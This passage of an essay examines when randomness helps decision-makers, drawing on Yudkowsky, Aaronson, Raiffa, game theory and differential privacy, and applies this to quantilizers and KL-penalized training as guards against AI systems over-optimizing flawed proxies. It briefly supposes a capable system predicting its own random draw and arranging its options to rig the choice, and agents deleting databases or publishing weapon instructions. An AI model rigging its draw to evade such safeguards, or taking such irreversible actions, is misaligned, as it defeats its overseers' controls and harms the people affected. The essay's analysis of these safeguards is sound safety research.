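Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, took the argument further in two blog posts in November 2008. In *Worse Than Random*, he imagines a lock with 160,000 combinations. A program that keeps trying 0-0-0-0 will almost certainly never open it. One that tries random combinations will take 160,000 attempts on average, and one that tries every combination in order will take half as many, because it never repeats a failure. Yudkowsky concludes that randomness helps only where the existing method is worse than random, and that anyone who knows enough to see this can usually find a better nonrandom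 method. He allows exceptions for defeating an intelligent opponent and for saving computing power.

In the second post, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, he examines a method that does seem to benefit from randomness. A program hears yes-or-no predictions from several experts and has to make its own. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and the program halves an expert's weight each time that expert is wrong. The fixed version predicts whichever answer has more weight behind it. The random version predicts yes with a probability equal to the share of the weight behind yes. If there are ten experts and the best of them makes 20 mistakes, the fixed version makes at most 56 mistakes, while the random version makes at most about 32 on average.

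According to Yudkowsky, the first proof allows for an adversary who knows exactly what the program will predict, while the second assumes the adversary can't see the random digits. If the adversary had a copy of the digits, the improvement would disappear. He therefore predicted that the version without randomness would do better on real problems, where no adversary knows what the program will predict. A commenter who simulated a set of independent experts found that it did.

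The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed in the comments that once the probabilities of different problems are settled, a random method can't beat the best fixed one on average. But programmers seldom know those probabilities, and they may want a guarantee that holds for every problem. One of his examples amounts to searching 1,000 drawers, a quarter of which contain a coin, to find out whether the coins are all in the left half or all in the right half. Someone who knows the order in which a fixed program opens drawers can place the coins so that it has to open at least 251 to be sure. A program that opens drawers at random needs about four on average, wherever the coins are.

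In *The Power of Noise* (2014), Jacob Steinhardt also accepted the argument about averages, but he argued that guarantees are useful in practice because programmers reuse the same software in many settings and can't count on its inputs following a particular pattern. He added that randomness can help even against an opponent who isn't superintelligent, since anyone losing at rock-paper-scissors to a better player can stop losing on average by choosing at random.

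Randomness can help even when there is no opponent. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post mentioned quicksort, a common method for sorting lists. Its simplest form is slowest on lists that are already in order, which are common in practice. Making some of its choices at random avoids this problem.

A maximizer tends to run into its own worst case for a similar reason. Its designer doesn't know where the proxy goes wrong, but a search for the highest score leads towards whatever the proxy overrates most. A worst-case guarantee is therefore more reasonable for a maximizer than for a program that follows expert advice. Yudkowsky's objection still has some force, because a designer who knows about this tendency could discount high scores and then pick a single action, though she would have to know how much to discount them.

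### The worst case and who moves first

The mathematics of randomizing against a worst case comes from game theory. A soccer player who always shoots penalties to the left will fail once goalkeepers know it. One who picks left or right with equal probability will send the ball away from the goalkeeper half the time, whatever the goalkeeper does. In 1928 John von Neumann proved a general result about games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. LaValle's *9.3.3 Randomized Strategies* explains that if both players may randomize, such a game always has a pair of strategies from which neither can gain on average by switching. Taylor's optimality theorem for quantilizers uses a game of this type, in which an adversary decides where the hidden harm lies.

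Randomizing can also help someone who has no opponent but doesn't know the odds. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, used thought experiments with urns to argue that people often prefer known odds to unknown ones. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, ran a version with two urns. One holds 49 white balls and 51 red, and the other holds 100 balls, each green or yellow, in unknown proportions. The experimenter draws one ball from each urn, and a player wins by betting correctly on white, green or yellow.

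Many people bet on white. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that they could do better by tossing a coin and betting on green if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. If a share *g* of the second urn's balls are green, the chance of winning is

½ × *g* + ½ × (1 − *g*) = ½

This is 50% whatever the urn contains, compared with 49% for white. A bet on green alone guarantees nothing, because there may be no green balls.

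Raiffa was defending the standard theory, under which nobody needs the coin. Someone with settled beliefs must think that either green or yellow has at least a 50% chance, and can just bet on that color. But for someone without such beliefs, the coin guarantees a better chance of winning than any single bet does. A designer who can't say where her proxy fails is in much the same position.

The coin's drawback is that a player who gets heads then holds a bet on green at unknown odds, and may want to switch to white. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, argues that people may therefore value a coin tossed before the uncertain event less than one tossed after it.

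In one version of their experiment, Kuzmics and colleagues offered Raiffa's bet as a fourth option. A third party would toss the coin after the experimenter had drawn the balls, so participants couldn't back out. After watching two short videos about the consequences, 55% of participants chose the coin and 23% chose white. In another version, participants could only imagine tossing a coin before they bet, and 58% chose white after similar videos. Each group had only about 60 people, but the difference suggests that many participants wanted a random choice they couldn't reverse.

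A quantilizer needs the same commitment, so its designer has to make the draw final. The action it draws usually scores lower on its proxy than the best one available, so a system that could reconsider using the same proxy would switch to the best action and become a maximizer.

The guarantee also depends on nobody responding to the result of the draw. If an opponent could fill the second urn after seeing how the coin landed, Raiffa's bet would never win. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) models intermediate cases, where part of the uncertainty is settled before the choice and part afterwards, so randomizing removes only some of the danger. For example, if 50 balls are already in the urn and an opponent adds the other 50 after seeing the bet, the coin guarantees only a 25% chance of winning, and white is the better bet.

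Most hidden harms in an AI system's options don't depend on the draw. For example, whether a command would delete a company's backups is settled before the system picks it. The guarantee is less reliable if people or other AI systems watch what the system does and react.

### The exponential mechanism

Research on differential privacy, a standard for publishing results without revealing much about any one person's data, produced a random rule designed to resist manipulation by outsiders. The rule has the same mathematical form as a method for training language models. McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007), showed that if each person's report has little effect on the outcome, each person has little to gain by lying.

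Their exponential mechanism gives every possible outcome a score based on people's reports, and then picks an outcome with probability proportional to

exp(*ε* × score / (2Δ))

Here Δ is the most that one person's report can change any score, and *ε* sets how strongly the mechanism favors high scores. If one person changes their report, each outcome's weight changes by a factor of at most exp(*ε*/2), and so does the sum of all the weights. An outcome's probability is its weight divided by that sum, so it changes by a factor of at most exp(*ε*). If *ε* is 0.1, that factor is about 1.105, so lying can't raise a person's expected payoff by more than about 10.5%, provided payoffs can't be negative.

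Ted's *Choosing things privately with the exponential mechanism* introduces the exponential mechanism with a poll to choose the best science-fiction books of the year. Suppose two books are left, with 520 and 480 votes, and *ε* is 0.1. The leading book has an 88% chance of winning. If one of its supporters switches sides, that chance falls to 87%. Under simple majority, the same voter would usually have no effect but could decide a very close race.

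The protection is much weaker against a group. An author who bribes 40 of the leading book's supporters to switch raises the trailing book's chance of winning from 12% to 88%. Together, *k* people can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most exp(*kε*), which is about 55 for this group.

The optimal policy under a KL penalty gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to π₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*). This is the exponential mechanism weighted by the reference model's probability, π₀(*y*). *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) proves that the privacy guarantee still holds. If changing one record in the data can't move any reward by more than Δ, it can't change any answer's probability by a factor of more than exp(2Δ/*β*).

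The guarantee is only useful if Δ is small. With *β* at 0.2, a record that can shift a reward by 0.001 changes probabilities by at most 1%. A record that can shift a reward by 1 could make an answer about 22,000 times as likely. Developers can't easily show that Δ is small when the reward model is a large neural network, since a few unusual training examples might greatly change its score for an unusual answer. The proof also concerns the ideal policy, which real training only approximates.

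Where the conditions hold, this is a real link between lotteries and AI systems, because it limits how much a person can influence the model by submitting false comparisons. But it does nothing about errors that don't depend on any one person. If most people who compare answers prefer confident ones, the reward model will overrate confidence even if each person's effect on it is negligible.

Quantilizers have the opposite strengths. A tiny increase in an action's score can move it above the cutoff, much as a small raise could move an H-1B worker to a higher wage level and add a lottery entry. But no score, however large, can raise the action's probability above the cap.

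| Rule | A slight increase in one action's score | A huge score for a rare harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | Can change the choice completely | Makes the action certain |
| 0.1-quantilizer | Can take an action from impossible to 10 times its base probability | Makes the action at most 10 times as likely |
| KL-penalized policy | Changes probabilities by a small factor | Can make the action almost certain |

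A designer can get some of both protections from a strict KL penalty on a bounded reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and *β* is about 0.43, no answer can become more than 10 times as likely, and small changes in the reward still have small effects. The average score is lower than the 0.1-quantilizer's, which Taylor's theorem shows is the highest possible under the same cap.

### Outsiders and the agent's own proxy

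The Athenian draw depended on secrecy. If the magistrates had used a published list of random digits, a briber could have read it and known which jurors to pay. A quantilizer could safely use the same list, provided nobody could use it to make the chosen action harmful. The protection comes from spreading its choices over many actions, which doesn't require the digits to be secret.

A commenter on *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* compared randomness to poison, which can benefit you only if you use it on others. Athens used randomness on litigants when it drew jurors by lot. The designer of a quantilizer uses it on her own system because she doesn't trust the system's measure of success. The Athenians had no similar reason for drawing jurors.

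Some fixed action must be at least as good as the average of a random draw, but as one of Yudkowsky's commenters noted, the chooser still has to find it. In the example with 1,000 actions, 99 of the 100 in the quantilizer's pool are harmless. Any of these 99 would be a better choice than the draw, but the designer can't tell which they are.

An AI system that deals with opponents needs secrecy as well. A commenter on *Can noise have power?* describes a rock-paper-scissors programming contest that included a player that chose at random. One entry beat this player by working out the state of the random number generator and predicting the player's next choice. A trading or security agent would be similarly exposed if others could predict its draws.

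A capable system might predict its own draw. If it also wrote the list of options, it could in principle put a favored action at the position the next random number would select, much as Darius rigged his draw by arranging for his horse to neigh. The designer can prevent this by dividing control, as Elster suggested for natural lotteries. One program would fix the list, and another would then generate the number.

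### Who can check the draw?

Elster points out that a lottery seems fair only if people believe the device is unbiased. He imagines a teacher who can give something to ten of twenty pupils and chooses them by matching their names with a list of zeros and ones. However random the list looks, the pupils may suspect that the teacher picked it to help a favorite. Public draws, such as Brazil's audit lotteries, address this suspicion by letting people watch.

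A language model's draw takes place inside a computer, where users can't see it. A developer can change the odds or remove the randomness, for example by making the model always write its most likely next token, and a user can't tell from one answer. As a partial remedy, several parties could each use cryptography to commit to a secret number, reveal their numbers only after the list of options is final, and use the total to make the draw. If at least one party chose its number at random and kept it secret until then, nobody could have controlled the result.

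This would prove that nobody rigged the draw, but a quantilizer's safety depends mostly on the base probabilities and scores the system assigns beforehand. Venetians at least knew who sat on the Great Council, whereas a language model's pool is all the answers it might give, and nobody can list them.

Testing can reveal common problems but not rare ones. To be 95% confident that a system takes a harmful action less than once in a million decisions, a tester would need to watch about three million independent decisions without seeing one. The test conditions would also have to match those in which people later use the system, which is difficult for an agent that works on new tasks every day.

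### When a bad pick is permanent

Institutions can tolerate bad luck in a draw partly because they can replace whoever it picks. An unworthy official in Florence left office after two months. If a grant lottery funds a worthless project, the funder loses one grant and draws again next year. Some lotteries have permanent results, since a drafted soldier may die, but the government can still stop the draft.

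Many actions by AI systems are reversible too. A programmer can discard bad code, and an editor can reject a bad draft. But an agent might delete the only copy of a database or publish instructions for a weapon, and no later draw can make up for the mistake. The quantilizer's guarantee limits only average harm, which can look acceptable even if disaster is likely at some point.

In the example with 1,000 actions, the 0.1-quantilizer takes the harmful action once in 100 draws on average. If the same decision comes up 100 times and the system makes a new draw each time, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. If it draws once and repeats that action each time, the chance is 1%. The expected number of harmful actions is one in both cases, but repeating the first draw is far safer when a single disaster is irreversible.

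Athens drew its jurors again each morning because a briber could have exploited a lasting assignment, but an AI system whose only concern is a flawed proxy may be better off repeating the action it drew first. Repetition also gives people time to study the action, and they can test it in a simulation before the system uses it. This works only when the decision is the same each time. An agent on a long project faces new decisions and has to draw again for each one, so its designer would need to limit the total risk across all the draws or require a person to approve any action that can't be undone.
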